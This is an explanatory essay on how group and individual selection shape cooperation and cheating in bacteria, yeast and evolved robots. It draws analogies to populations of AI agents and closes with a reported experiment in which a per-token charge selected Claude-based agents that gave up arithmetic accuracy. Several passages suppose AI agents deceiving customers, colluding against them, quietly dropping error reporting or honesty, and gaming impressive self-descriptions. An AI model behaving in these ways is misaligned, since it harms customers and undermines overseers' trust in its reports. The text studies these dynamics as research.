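For the main experiment, the researchers divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. Whenever a line died, they replaced it with a copy of a surviving line from the same population. About five of the eight lines died in each generation, so selection between lines was very strong. In a parallel treatment, they followed the same schedule but excluded the cheaters by transferring mat-forming cells at both stages. After ten generations, they compared the evolved bacteria with newly formed mat-formers that had not been through the experiment.

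The researchers measured a line's fitness by how many new mats it left in competition with a marked strain, and cell fitness by how many cells a mat contained after six days.

| | Cheaters found new mats | Cheaters excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness of lines | Rose | Rose |
| Fitness of cells | Fell | Rose |
| Production of smooth cells | Earlier and more reliable | Later and in fewer mats |

When the researchers excluded cheaters, better cell growth was enough to explain why the lines improved, because mats whose cells grew better left more new mats. The mats were also less likely to produce cheaters, which suggests that suppression of cheating may have begun to evolve.

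When cheaters founded the new mats, the lines improved. They had become better at switching between the two cell types on schedule, and this ability predicted how many new mats they left. Yet their mats contained fewer cells, and the smooth cells grew no faster. Hammerschmidt and colleagues call this fitness decoupling, because the groups' success no longer followed from the success of their individual cells.

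The difference between the treatments came from the life cycle, which determined what a group had to do to reproduce. Both treatments began each mat from a single colony, so neither relatedness at the start nor strong selection between lines can explain the difference.

The most successful line had evolved a genetic switch. A mutation had damaged *mutS*, a gene that helps repair copying errors. A run of seven identical DNA letters in another gene, *wspR*, then gained or lost a letter unusually often. An extra letter turned *wspR* off and made the cell smooth, and losing that letter turned the gene back on. When the researchers restored the normal *mutS*, the line became much worse at completing the cycle.

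This switch arose in one line and spread to all eight lines of its population. It also raised the mutation rate elsewhere in the genome, and by the eleventh generation the line differed from its ancestor by 53 mutations. In Lenski's populations, damaged DNA repair had allowed many unused functions to decay. Selection between groups can therefore preserve a function that groups need while speeding up the loss of others.

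Decoupling here means only that short-term growth no longer matched long-term survival; cells still had to leave descendants for the line to persist. Hammerschmidt and colleagues counted cells at the end of one stage, but a line's success depended on many stages. After ten generations, a cell in a smaller mat whose line survives can have more descendants than a cell in a crowded mat that dies out. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022), which three of the original researchers co-wrote, examines the limits of the decoupling metaphor.

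### What selection between groups rewards

Selection can act on groups before they have evolved a way of reproducing. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* describes reeds in a pond as a possible natural setting. Each reed can hold a separate mat, and when one mat dies, cells from another can replace it. The surroundings impose births and deaths on the groups, as the experimenters did with their tubes. A company that closes unprofitable teams of AI agents and copies profitable ones would do the same.

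Under such an arrangement, the traits that spread depend on what a group must do to found new groups. In *P. aeruginosa*, tubes did so by growing densely in scarce iron, which favoured sharing. In the mats that reproduced through smooth cells, lines survived by producing cheaters on time. Both can fit biologists' definition of cooperation. According to West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, a trait is cooperative if it benefits another individual and selection favours it at least partly because of that benefit. The definition does not require goodwill or any benefit to individuals outside the group.

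A developer who selects teams of agents, or their shared prompts, by joint profit might therefore preserve honesty between teammates. The same selection might also favour teams that deceive customers, if deception raises profits and nobody penalises it.

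## Yeast that digests sugar outside the cell: partial private returns and local spread

A shared good can survive even in a well-mixed population, where producers aren't grouped together, if each producer keeps a little of what it makes. Baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, is the best-studied case. It prefers the simple sugars glucose and fructose, but it can live on sucrose (table sugar) by making invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into those two. Sanchez and Gore explain in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics* (2013) that yeast secretes invertase into the space between the cell membrane and the cell wall. The producer captures only about 1% of the resulting glucose and fructose, and the rest diffuses away to other cells.

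Making invertase uses resources, so cheaters can gain here too. Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, mixed producers with cheaters that lacked the invertase gene. Each type gained when it was rare, and in most mixtures neither eliminated the other, according to Allen and Nowak (2013), in *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*. Part of the producers' disadvantage may have come not from making invertase but from a defective gene for making histidine, an amino acid they therefore had to take from the liquid.

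### Why a private share of one percent is enough

A simple model shows how so small a share can protect producers. Suppose each producer's invertase yields one unit of simple sugar. The producer keeps a share ε, and the rest spreads evenly over all cells. If a fraction f of the cells are producers, a cheater gets (1 − ε)f units and a producer gets ε more. Growth depends on sugar through some function g, and making invertase reduces growth by c, so

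producer's growth = g(ε + (1 − ε)f) − c

cheater's growth = g((1 − ε)f).

When producers are very rare, f is close to zero, and a producer outgrows the cheaters if

g(ε) − g(0) > c.

In the table, ε is 1%. The other assumptions are invented: c is 0.02, and growth equals the square root of the sugar a cell gets, so the first traces of sugar add the most growth.

| Producers' share of the population | Producer's growth | Cheater's growth | Type that gains |
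|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.080 | 0.000 | Producers |
| 5.8% | 0.240 | 0.240 | Neither |
| 50% | 0.691 | 0.704 | Cheaters |
| Almost all | 0.980 | 0.995 | Cheaters |

When a producer is surrounded by starving cheaters, the 1% of the sugar it digests that it keeps for itself adds 0.1 to its growth, five times what it loses by making the enzyme. The same 1% adds almost nothing among well-fed producers, so a cheater grows faster there.

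If growth equalled the amount of sugar, a producer would gain 0.01 from its private share and lose 0.02, whatever its neighbours did. This would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, because cheaters would outgrow producers at every frequency even though a population of producers would grow faster than a population of cheaters. The game in the table is instead a Snowdrift game, named after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer to let the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck.

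Calling the producers cooperators can therefore mislead. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* points out that rare producers have a substantial growth advantage in a sucrose-only medium, so the two types are unequal even when the shared sugar is set aside. In a well-mixed flask, invertase production survives because each producer keeps 1% of the sugar it digests, since the other 99% helps cheaters as much as other producers. An AI agent might similarly keep repairing a shared tool because it gets to use the repaired tool first, but this private benefit does not protect a value whose benefits go entirely to others.

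The private share can change. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* reports that producers spread when they kept more of the resource for themselves.

### What cheaters do to total growth

At the balance point in the table, every cell grows at 0.24, compared with 0.98 in a population made up almost entirely of producers. Coexistence keeps the trait in the population, but most individuals no longer have it and growth can be much slower.

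However, slower growth can still lead to an equal or larger final population. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found that a mixture of producers and cheaters produced more yeast than producers alone. The proposed explanation, described in Science News' *Doing their part by not doing their part*, is that producers on their own make a lot of invertase and use their food wastefully. Cheaters take up the extra glucose, which leads the producers to make less invertase and use the sucrose more efficiently.

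The most productive mixture may not last, though. In The Scientist's *Cheating yeast help group*, Gore objects that the ratio will keep changing if the two types grow at different rates, so researchers still have to work out where the population will end up.

It is also unclear how often yeast faces this contest outside the laboratory. Meadows (2010), in *The Upside of Slackers*, says that about a tenth of strains do not secrete invertase. But Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, found that all 110 wild strains they examined made the enzyme. They suggest that differences in invertase production may instead reflect local sucrose availability.

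### Density, recovery and collapse

The model above leaves out cell density. In a thin culture, producers are too far apart to build up a pool of glucose, so the little they keep for themselves matters more. In a dense culture, glucose is plentiful and cheaters grow faster than producers. Selection therefore depends on density, which in turn depends on how many producers there are.

Sanchez and Gore measured this feedback in 60 small cultures that started with different densities and different shares of producers. Every day for five days (about 50 generations), they moved 1/667 of each culture to fresh liquid. In many cultures, when cheaters became too common, glucose ran short and density fell, which favoured producers. As producers recovered, glucose and density rose, and cheaters began to gain again. These swings narrowed until producers made up about 8.6% of the cells.

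Cultures that started with too few producers died out. The producers' share rose as these cultures declined, because cheaters grew even more slowly. Cooperators can therefore become more common in a population that is going extinct.

In the cultures that survived, losing nine tenths of the producers barely affected total output. These cultures settled at about 57,800 cells per microlitre, against 59,600 for producers alone, a 3% difference that is within the measurement error. The difference became obvious when the researchers diluted the cultures more heavily.

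| Change in daily dilution | Producer-only cultures that survived | Mixed cultures that survived |
|---|---|---|
| From 667-fold to 32,000-fold for one day | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| From 667-fold to 1,739-fold at once | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| From 667-fold to 1,333-fold, then to 1,739-fold ten days later | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The number of producers left after a dilution probably explains most of this. At the densities Sanchez and Gore measured, a 32,000-fold dilution leaves about 370 producers in a producer-only culture and about 30 in a mixed one. The survivors in the mixed cultures could not make enough glucose to restart fast growth. When conditions worsened in two steps, the less dense culture had time to shift back towards producers before the second step.

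Sanchez and Gore tested only dilution, but they expect other shocks, such as a change in temperature, to have similar effects. If they are right, a firm that judged a population of AI agents by output could overlook a serious loss of values. A tenth of the agents might do enough error checking for the whole population in an ordinary month, but far too little after a sudden change in the work.

In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) engineered bacteria that needed a shared compound to survive a lethal stress. They found that a population crash caused by cheaters could help rescue the producers, provided that spatial mixing was limited. This fits the experiments in which regrouping into small groups favoured producers, since a crash leaves few cells to found each new group.

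### Producers at an advancing front

Yeast on a solid surface cannot move by itself. A colony spreads because growing cells push one another outwards, so relatives stay close together. In *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013) asked whether this spread alone could save producers that lose whenever the cells are mixed.

They first had to remove the producers' advantage when rare. They used a richer medium in which cheaters could grow without producers nearby, though more slowly than producers grow on their own. They also made the cheaters resistant to cycloheximide, a drug that slows growth, so adding more of it increased the producers' disadvantage. In shaken liquid with the drug, producers declined at every starting frequency. Giving cheaters another source of food had changed the same trait from a Snowdrift game to a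 Prisoner's Dilemma.

Van Dyken and colleagues then placed small drops of mixed cells on agar and let the colonies grow for a week. At first the producers declined about as fast as they did in liquid. But as the colonies spread, producers became more common, even when they had started at only 1%. When the researchers replaced the sucrose with glucose, which yeast can use without invertase, producers did not become more common. Their success on sucrose therefore depended on the benefit of the shared sugar.

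Chance and the producers' faster growth together produced this result. Only a few cells at the colony's edge give rise to each new stretch of the front, so chance repeatedly removes one type or the other. The colony soon divides into sectors, each with only producers or only cheaters at its outer edge. Having so few founders raises relatedness but does not by itself favour either type. Producers gain because their sectors grow faster, and as those sectors push ahead, they widen and cut off the neighbouring cheaters.

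Van Dyken and colleagues model the speeds using three more quantities: how quickly cells disperse (D), the baseline growth rate (W), and the benefit of living entirely among producers (b). Both b and c are fractions of W.

speed of a producer front = 2√(DW(1 + b − c))

speed of a cheater front = 2√(DW)

speed of cheaters invading producers from behind = 2√(DWc)

With b at 0.5 and c at 0.1, the values used in many of the simulations, producers advance about 18% faster than a front of cheaters. Cheaters invading from behind move at about 27% of the producers' speed, so the producers' territory keeps growing.

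Producers need competition between neighbouring sectors to gain ground. In simulations of a population that could spread only along a line, producers that began at 10% took over the front no more often than chance would predict, and less often as their disadvantage grew. On a line, a slower sector has no faster sector beside it to overtake it. According to the model, even a spiteful trait can stay ahead on a line if it first reaches the front by chance, while on a surface more productive neighbours tend to overtake it.

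A patch of producers must also be large enough to keep its sugar away from cheaters. *Optogenetic spatial patterning of cooperation in yeast populations* describes a strain that makes invertase only where researchers shine light on it, which let them create patches of producers. When a patch was smaller than the distance the sugar typically diffused, producing brought no clear benefit, and the result was equivalent to an even mixture of producers and cheaters.

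Expansion can also help producers by keeping density low at the edge. In *Range expansion promotes cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation*, Datta, Korolev and colleagues (2013) found that as yeast spread through a set of linked populations, producers became more common at the front and could outrun an invading wave of cheaters. *The Fate of Cooperation during Range Expansions* (Korolev, 2013) models how this happens. If selection favours producers strongly enough where cells are sparse, the mixed population splits into a leading wave of producers and a slower wave of cheaters. Otherwise, the cheaters travel with the producers, which slows the producers and lets the cheaters spread faster than they could alone.

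### Behind the front, and after the expansion stops

Cheaters continued to proliferate in the interior of the yeast colonies. Van Dyken and colleagues note that producers keep their advantage only while the population is expanding, and that maintaining it may require repeated cycles of expansion and contraction. Mixing also removes the advantage, because patches of a single type never form if cells or their offspring travel far enough to cross easily between sectors.

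Even repeated expansion does not reliably protect cooperation. In *The collapse of cooperation during range expansion of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Luo, Lu and colleagues put bacteria that spread by cooperative swarming through cycles of expansion on a solid surface. Cheaters invaded these populations but not well-mixed liquid cultures. Swarming bacteria move actively, which could blur the boundaries that kept yeast cheaters apart from producers. Cheaters also have something to exploit on a surface, because swarming is useful there.

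An AI firm could reproduce the yeast's arrangement by letting small teams open new markets and letting the most productive teams expand into neighbouring ones. The founding agents' values would then matter a great deal, because chance could establish a harmful value as easily as a helpful one. The firm would also have to restrict copying between markets, because if any agent could be copied into any market immediately, cheaters could enter new markets without first spreading through older ones.

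## Signals under selection in bacteria, yeast and robots

Unlike invertase, which helps any yeast cell that can absorb the sugar it releases, a signal has an effect only if another individual responds to it, so selection acts on the response as well as the signal. Making a signal uses resources, and responding can use many more if the signal switches on dozens of genes. A signal can also give rivals useful information, such as where food is. Experiments on bacteria have mostly studied the burden of responding, while work on yeast has measured the burden of maintaining signalling machinery, and experiments with robots have shown what happens when a signal helps competitors.

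### Bacteria that stop responding

*Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, the species in the iron experiments, coordinates its behaviour through quorum sensing. Each cell releases small signalling molecules, which build up as the population becomes denser. The main signal binds to a protein inside the cell called LasR, which switches on many other genes. One of these genes encodes a protease, an enzyme that digests protein outside the cell. A lone cell would lose most of the digested food to its surroundings, so making the protease is more useful when other cells are close by.

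In 2007 Stephen Diggle and colleagues compared normal bacteria with two mutants. One made no signal but could respond to it, and the other, called signal-blind, could not respond. Both mutants grew poorly when protein was their only food. The mutant that made no signal recovered when the researchers added signal, and the signal-blind mutant recovered when they added protease. In a rich liquid where the bacteria didn't need protease, both mutants outgrew the normal strain, so quorum sensing slows growth when it isn't needed.

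Both mutants spread when mixed with normal bacteria and grown on protein. According to Discover's *Cooperating bacteria are vulnerable to slackers*, the signal-blind mutant rose from 1% to 45% of the population in two days, and the mutant that made no signal rose from 3% to 66% in a separate culture. Their ratios to the normal strain increased about 81-fold and 63-fold. Because the starting shares differed, these figures can't show whether making the signal or responding to it is the greater burden.

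Kelsi Sandoz and colleagues found in the same year that such cheaters also arise on their own. They grew normal bacteria on protein and after 12 days isolated colonies that made very little protease, all with mutations in a key quorum-sensing gene. By day 20 these cheaters made up 40% of the cultures. LasR mutants usually stop increasing at 25 to 50%, according to *Bacterial Quorum Sensing and Microbial Community Interactions*. Many of Sandoz's cheaters later acquired mutations that restored protease production, so recovery was apparently easier here than for the mutants that had lost pyoverdine.

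LasR mutants spread mostly early in each round of growth. Feng, Kostylev and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of cheater invasion in a cooperating population of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, followed mixtures for 60 hours on casein, a milk protein. The mutants rose from 1% to 24% in the first day and then gained little for a while. Their share rose again near the end, but mainly because the normal cells were dying faster in liquid that had become alkaline, and exploiting the normal cells' protease contributed little.

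LasR mutants are also common in infections, but cheating may not be the reason. In *Metabolic basis for the evolution of a common pathogenic Pseudomonas aeruginosa variant*, Mould, Stevanovic and colleagues attribute their frequency to differences in how the mutants and the wild type regulate metabolism, rather than to interactions between them. A mutant that grows better on its own would spread even without cooperators to exploit.

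### Tying the shared enzyme to a private food

Dandekar, Chugani and Greenberg (2012), in *Bacterial quorum sensing and metabolic incentives to cooperate*, reported a way to hold LasR mutants back without sorting the bacteria into groups. It depends on a second food, adenosine, which is a building block of RNA:

1. Protease digests casein outside the cell, and all nearby cells can absorb the products.
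2. Another enzyme, Nuh, breaks down adenosine. It stays within the cell that made it, so most or all of the benefit is private.
3. Quorum sensing increases the production of both enzymes through LasR.
4. A mutation that disables LasR therefore saves the cell the resources that protease would use, but it also makes the cell worse at using adenosine.

When the bacteria had both foods, LasR mutants stayed much rarer than on casein alone.

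Schuster, Sexton and Hense (2017), in *Why Quorum Sensing Controls Private Goods*, express this as a game. All cells benefit equally from the protease around them. A normal cell loses c by making protease and gains q from the private food, while a LasR mutant does neither. Normal cells therefore win whenever

q > c.

Unlike Hamilton's rule, this condition does not include relatedness. A normal cell has the advantage even in a well-mixed population, and even if all its neighbours are cheaters.

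But the protection lasts only while one switch controls both enzymes. Quorum sensing delays Nuh, the private enzyme, until the population is dense, so a cell that made Nuh whenever adenosine was available could gain more from it. The table uses invented numbers to show what might follow. Protease production reduces growth by 1, and the private food adds 2 under the shared switch or 2.5 under a separate one.

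| Type of cell | Makes protease | Net gain, apart from neighbours' protease |
|---|---|---|
| One switch for both enzymes | Yes | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Switch broken | No | 0 |
| Separate switch for the private enzyme | Yes | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 |
| Separate switch, protease lost | No | 2.5 |

Cells with the shared switch resist the simple cheater in the second row, but they lose to cells with a separate switch. Those cells lose in turn to a new cheater that keeps the private food and makes no protease. Schuster and colleagues conclude that restraining cheaters is probably not why quorum sensing came to control private enzymes. One alternative is that dense populations may damage other cells and release their adenosine, which would make Nuh useful at high density.

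A private reward for responding to a signal also protects only the response, not the signal itself. Mund, Diggle and Harrison (2017), in *The Fitness of Pseudomonas aeruginosa Quorum Sensing Signal Cheats*, grew bacteria on a private food that they could use only after quorum sensing had switched on the necessary enzyme. Mutants that couldn't detect the signal gained no advantage, but mutants that made no signal still outcompeted the normal strain, because they could respond to their neighbours' signal and use the food.

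Researchers disagree about whether linkage explains the 2012 result. Schuster and colleagues mixed normal bacteria with about 1% LasR mutants and found that adding adenosine to casein did not affect the mutants' rise. They point out that quorum sensing increases the enzyme Nuh only about fivefold, and that with so much adenosine available, uptake probably limits growth more than Nuh does. They suggest that Dandekar's bacteria had gradually adapted to live on adenosine, which would have left little advantage in cheating.

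Feng and colleagues then ran a similar test and got the opposite result. With adenosine present, LasR mutants failed to spread whether they started at 1% or 10% of the population. The cultures were too short for the slow adaptation that Schuster and colleagues had proposed. The effect was clearest after growth had stopped, when the mutants died faster than normal cells for unknown reasons. The two tests may therefore disagree partly because the groups counted their bacteria at different times.

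Feng and colleagues also examined a strain that had adapted to adenosine and carried ten copies of the Nuh gene. When they removed LasR from it, the mutant grew on adenosine as well as its parent did when each grew alone. Because the mutant could still use this private food without LasR, it should have spread by the reasoning in the table. It stayed rare in mixtures, even when adenosine was the only food. So adenosine seems to restrain these cheaters, but loss of the private food cannot be the whole cause.

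An AI developer could build a similar link by training an agent so that recording its errors for other agents also produces notes it needs for its own work. A variant that skipped this step would do its own work less well. The protection would end once the agent could get equally good notes another way, so the developer would have to watch for such substitutes as well as for agents that stop reporting.

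### Poison, company and relatives

Quorum sensing also controls the production of hydrogen cyanide, a poison that can harm cheaters, but the bacteria that release it need protection too. Yan, Asfahl and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional quorum-sensing induction of a cyanide-insensitive terminal oxidase*, found that cells with working quorum sensing switch on a respiratory enzyme that resists cyanide, while cheaters with defective quorum sensing do not. This again links a shared product to a private benefit, but here the benefit is protection from a danger the cooperators themselves create.

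*Collaboration between a temperate phage and Pseudomonas aeruginosa quorum sensing constrains social cheats* (2025) describes a strain that limits LasR mutants without making cyanide. It does this through the combined effect of quorum sensing and a virus that can lie dormant in bacterial DNA. In the same experiment, a standard laboratory strain without a gene for making cyanide eventually stopped growing on casein.

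Normal cells can also lose less to cheaters by making less enzyme when cheaters are common. A cell that detects the signal releases more of it, so a population with many signal-blind cheaters contains less signal, and its normal cells make less enzyme. Allen, McNally and colleagues (2016) measured this adjustment in *Quorum sensing protects bacterial co-operation from exploitation by cheats* and showed that it allows cooperation to persist at lower relatedness than it otherwise could.

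When Rumbaugh, Trivedi and colleagues let normal bacteria and LasR mutants compete in infected mice, high relatedness favoured the normal strain and low relatedness favoured the mutant, as in Diggle's cultures. Popat, Pollitt and colleagues likewise found, in *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signalling*, that honest signalling broke down when the bacteria's interests conflicted. Their bacteria that evolved at low relatedness also killed fewer infected insects. The loss of cooperation among bacteria helped the host, and customers might similarly benefit if AI agents colluding against them lost the ability to coordinate.

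### The price of an idle mating signal

Baker's yeast can reproduce by dividing or by mating, in which two cells of opposite mating types fuse. Each type releases a pheromone, a chemical signal that the other detects. A cell that senses a partner stops dividing and prepares to mate. In a laboratory culture with only one mating type, cells have no partners, yet they keep making low levels of the proteins needed for mating.

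In *The cost of gene expression underlies a fitness trade-off in yeast*, Lang, Murray and Botstein (2009) measured how much this readiness slows growth. They spread yeast on plates containing pheromone, where normal cells stopped dividing and only mutants that had lost the response could form colonies. Excluding a few unusually slow growers, these mutants grew an average of 1.5% faster per generation than normal yeast. The fittest, which had almost silenced 23 mating-related genes, grew about 2% faster. At a 2% disadvantage, yeast that can still mate would fall from half of a population to 1% in about 230 generations.

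Yeast missing only the pheromone receptor could no longer sense a partner, but it kept making the other proteins and grew no faster. Deleting a component that keeps the 23 genes active raised growth by 0.8 to 1.7%. The yeast that lost its sensors in a chemostat benefited for a different reason, which is that some of those sensors had been restraining growth.

If the 23 genes contribute equally, silencing one adds only about 0.1% to growth, too little for most laboratory tests to detect. Lang and colleagues estimate that selection on a difference of that size still outweighs chance in populations of more than about a thousand. A value that slows an AI agent by 0.1% might therefore disappear from a large population of copies without any developer noticing that it was a disadvantage.

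The same experiments show how often a signal must be useful to survive. Two natural versions of a gene called *GPA1* differ in how active they keep the mating pathway. The more active version reduces growth by about 1% per generation but improves success by about 30% each time the yeast mates. Dividing the gain by the loss gives the break-even point:

30% per mating ÷ 1% per generation = 30 generations between matings.

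The more active version spreads if the yeast mates more often than that, and the quieter version spreads if it mates less often. A firm could use the same calculation to decide how often to audit its AI agents for honest reporting, if it knew how much honesty slowed the agents and how much an audit rewarded them for it.

Fission yeast, a distant relative of baker's yeast, has a similar trade-off. In *Context-dependent activation and evolutionary buffering of a mating pheromone in fission yeast* (2026), researchers tested 19 versions of a pheromone that differed at one position. Most became more common when the yeast could mate and rarer when it only grew. Baker's yeast reduces the problem by adjusting its mating response. According to *Sensory input attenuation allows predictive sexual response in yeast*, the full response slows growth substantially but leads to more matings, and the cells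 switch it on more strongly when potential partners make up a larger share of the population.

### When partners choose the strongest signal

Competition can also strengthen a signal. Rogers and Greig (2008), in *Experimental evolution of a sexually selected display in yeast*, began with yeast in which 99% of cells carried a gene for weak pheromone production and 1% carried one for strong production. In six populations, cells sending the pheromone outnumbered potential partners by 99 to 1, so they had to compete for mates. In another six, the ratio was reversed, and almost any sender could find a partner.

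After 13 rounds of mating and growth, the strong-signal gene rose from 1% to an average of 85% where competition was intense, but averaged 5.6% where partners were plentiful. Partners offered equal numbers of stronger and weaker signallers had chosen the stronger in 91% of matings, which was enough to drive the change.

In one of the six highly competitive populations, by contrast, the strong-signal gene reached 69% by round nine and then fell to 23%. This was probably because a helpful mutation had arisen in a cell with the weak-signal gene, which would be another case of hitchhiking.

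Rogers and Greig detected no effect of the stronger signal on growth, but their measurements varied by about 5% between trials, so they could easily have missed a 1% disadvantage like the one in Lang's yeast. It is also unclear what partners gained by choosing a stronger signal. It might indicate a healthy cell, or responding to it might simply guide a cell to the nearest partner. Bostrom's doubt about costly displays applies here, since selection for being chosen can preserve a display without preserving anything worth having. If customers choose AI agents by how impressively they describe their own honesty, they will favour impressive descriptions, whether or not the agents are honest.

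### Robots that helped or misled one another

A new signal is difficult to evolve because the signal and the response to it are each useless without the other. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* notes that either trait alone may be neutral or harmful, so selection can remove it before the other appears. In 2007, Dario Floreano and colleagues studied how robots might overcome this obstacle. Small colonies of robots searched for food in an arena that also contained poison, which looked the same from a distance. The robots could emit blue light that others could see, but their initial programs gave the light no meaning.

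The researchers formed colonies of either genetically similar or unrelated robots, and bred the next generation from either the most successful individuals or the most successful colonies. Useful signals evolved readily among similar robots, and also among unrelated robots when the researchers selected whole colonies. When the robots were unrelated and the researchers selected individuals, the robots evolved to mislead one another with their lights, and their colonies collected less food than colonies without lights.

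Colony selection worked among unrelated robots because a robot gained nothing by outdoing the rest of its colony, which is much the same reason that equal chances protected iron-sharing bacteria. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* adds that relatedness need not come from common descent, since robots that learn from one another can also evolve to give up some of their own chance of survival to help those they share information with. AI agents that learn from each other's output might become related in the same sense, if what they learn includes the disposition to help.

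Floreano and colleagues found that robots evolved several signalling systems that differed in efficiency, and once one was established, a better one rarely replaced it. A single robot that changed its signal would have confused the others, which still responded to the old one.

### Why the robots never hid the food completely

In 2009, Sara Mitri, Floreano and Laurent Keller studied the conflict between competing robots more closely. At first the robots emitted light at random. As they became better at finding food, they gathered around it, which made the area near the food the brightest. Other robots evolved to approach the light. This crowded the food, so robots that emitted less light near it gained an advantage. The population soon gave away much less information about the food's location, but never stopped entirely.

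As the robots' lights revealed less about where the food was, selection for hiding that information weakened. Once the light near food was only slightly brighter than elsewhere, approaching it hardly helped other robots find food, so a robot lost little by emitting light there. Random mutations continued to produce robots that lit up near food, and selection was now too weak to remove them all. The population settled into a state where the lights carried little information, and individual robots varied considerably in how they used them.

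A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Let x be the share of robots that light up near food. Suppose their disadvantage is kx, so that it shrinks as they become rare, and mutation turns other robots into emitters at a rate m per generation. The two processes balance when

x = √(m ÷ k).

If k is 10% and m is one in a thousand, emitters settle at 10% of the population. With a constant disadvantage of 10%, they would settle at only 1%.

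Without mutation, emitters would eventually disappear, but very slowly. With k at 10%, they would take about 1,000 generations to fall from half of the population to 1%, compared with about 44 at a constant disadvantage of 10%. Copying AI agents accurately would therefore not preserve a disclosure that helps rivals, although the last agents that make the disclosure could persist for a long time. By then, their rivals would have little reason to pay attention to it.

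## Language-model agents in a market that charges for tokens

The robots inherited simple control programs, whereas a language-model agent can inherit its system prompt, which is ordinary English text. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when prompts survive or disappear according to how much money the agents make. In a market that charged agents for every token they wrote, the agents became much worse at arithmetic, their only job, even though nothing in the market rewarded wrong answers.

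Each population had 20 agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each round, all the agents received the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Their only tool was for submitting an answer. The researchers had switched off the model's separate thinking mode, so the agents had to write out any working in their responses.

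When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers removed it and picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote the parent's prompt "with variation", and a new agent started with the rewritten prompt. Each run lasted 25 rounds, and each condition had ten runs. Nobody told the agents, or the model that rewrote their prompts, how the market paid. The agents got no feedback and remembered nothing from earlier rounds, so they could not plan for the market.

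### One agent's balance

Every agent started with 1,000 units and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. One market charged 1 unit per token and had no penalty for wrong answers. The other fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer but did not charge for tokens.

In the first round of the token market, agents wrote 309 tokens on average. At that rate, an agent would lose 209 units per round even if all its answers were right, and its balance would fall from 1,000 to −45 by round five, leaving it bankrupt. An agent made a profit only if it used fewer than 100 tokens.

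In the market with fines, an agent gained 100 units for a right answer and lost 400 for a wrong one, so it needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. Three mistakes in a row at the start would bankrupt it. At the first-round accuracy of 37%, the average loss was 215 units per round, almost the same as in the token market, so a typical agent began under similar financial pressure in both.

### What changed in 25 rounds

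In a third condition, the researchers made no payments. Each round, they replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of randomly chosen parents.

| | Tokens charged for | Wrong answers fined | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 10% | 37% to 94% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 309 to 160 | 312 to 443 | 310 to 383 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
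| Final agents in the largest lineage | 93% | 47% | 32% |

The token market replaced about two agents per round, so the population turned over about two and a half times in a run. That is far fewer than the hundreds of generations a trait with a 1% disadvantage takes to become rare. Selection was strong because prompts differed greatly in how much money they lost. Selection had probably not finished, since an agent using 160 tokens still loses 60 units per round.

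Some evolved prompts from the market with fines included instructions to work step by step and "Double-check your calculations". In the token market, prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Pilgrim and colleagues chose these fragments as illustrations, so the fragments don't show how common each instruction was.

In eight of the ten token-market runs, every final agent descended from a single founder. Some narrowing happens by chance, and the populations without selection lost about two thirds of their founding lineages. But none of them ended with only one lineage, even though they replaced agents at almost the same rate as the token market. This matters for values because other features of the winning founder's prompt, such as the lack of an instruction to be honest, can spread even if they didn't help it win.

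### Why the experiment needed a control without selection

A language model does not rewrite prompts at random, so a population's prompts can change in a consistent direction without any selection. Accuracy in the control rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was statistically significant before Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for making twelve tests (p = 0.039), but not after (p = 0.117). Ten runs are too few to tell whether it was due to chance. Rewriting may well tend to add instructions that make the model show more of its working.

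If so, comparing the first and last rounds is misleading. By that comparison, fines raised accuracy by 57 percentage points and token charges lowered it by 27. Compared with the control's final accuracy, fines raised it by only 27 points and token charges lowered it by 57. The second comparison is better for the token market, which replaced agents at the same rate as the control. The market with fines replaced only 0.74 agents per round and so had far fewer rewrites, so the control probably overstates how much rewriting contributed there.

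Other experiments confirm that language models favour certain results when they rewrite. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models modify a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. In 87% of 150 such chains, the program took fewer than 20 different structural forms, whereas random mutation produced about 143. The number of forms depended heavily on the wording of the instruction, ranging from fewer than two for "a small mutation" to about 140 for "exploratory modifications". In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues passed texts along chains of language models and found that properties such as toxicity drifted towards typical values, more strongly when the instructions were open-ended. The instruction in the market experiment was also fairly open-ended, as it allowed the model to add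 or remove sentences and constraints.

Earlier work on selection among language-model agents lacked such a control. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, acknowledge that a tendency in the model to write more generous or less generous strategies could explain part of the change they saw. Cooper also had to separate mutation from selection in the ribose experiments.

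### How a charge on tokens removed accuracy

Token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, and the correlation was nearly as strong within each condition, including the one without selection. The link therefore comes from the model rather than the markets.

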